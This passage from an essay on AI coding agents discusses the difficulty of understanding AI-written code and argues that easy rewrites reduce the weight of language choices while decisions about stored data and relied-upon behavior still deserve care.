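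Programmers also have to work to understand AI-written code. *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* gives a first-hand account of skimming and merging a feature by Claude that passed its tests, then being unable to explain three days later how it worked. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that in a survey for Undo, which sells debugging tools, the main bottleneck had moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it.

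I think easier rewriting makes some early decisions less important, mainly the choice of language and tools in a project with thorough tests. Bun's port was quick to check because its developers had already spent years building such tests. A team that doesn't understand its code and has few tests would have trouble telling whether a rewrite had worked.

A faithful rewrite also preserves bad decisions. If agents moved the shop's code to Rust, the new version would still refund 92 francs for a 95-franc purchase. An agent could redesign refunds once somebody spotted the fault, but no rewrite could recover exchange rates that the shop never saved. Decisions about what a system stores and which of its behaviors other people's software can rely on are therefore still worth making carefully at the start.
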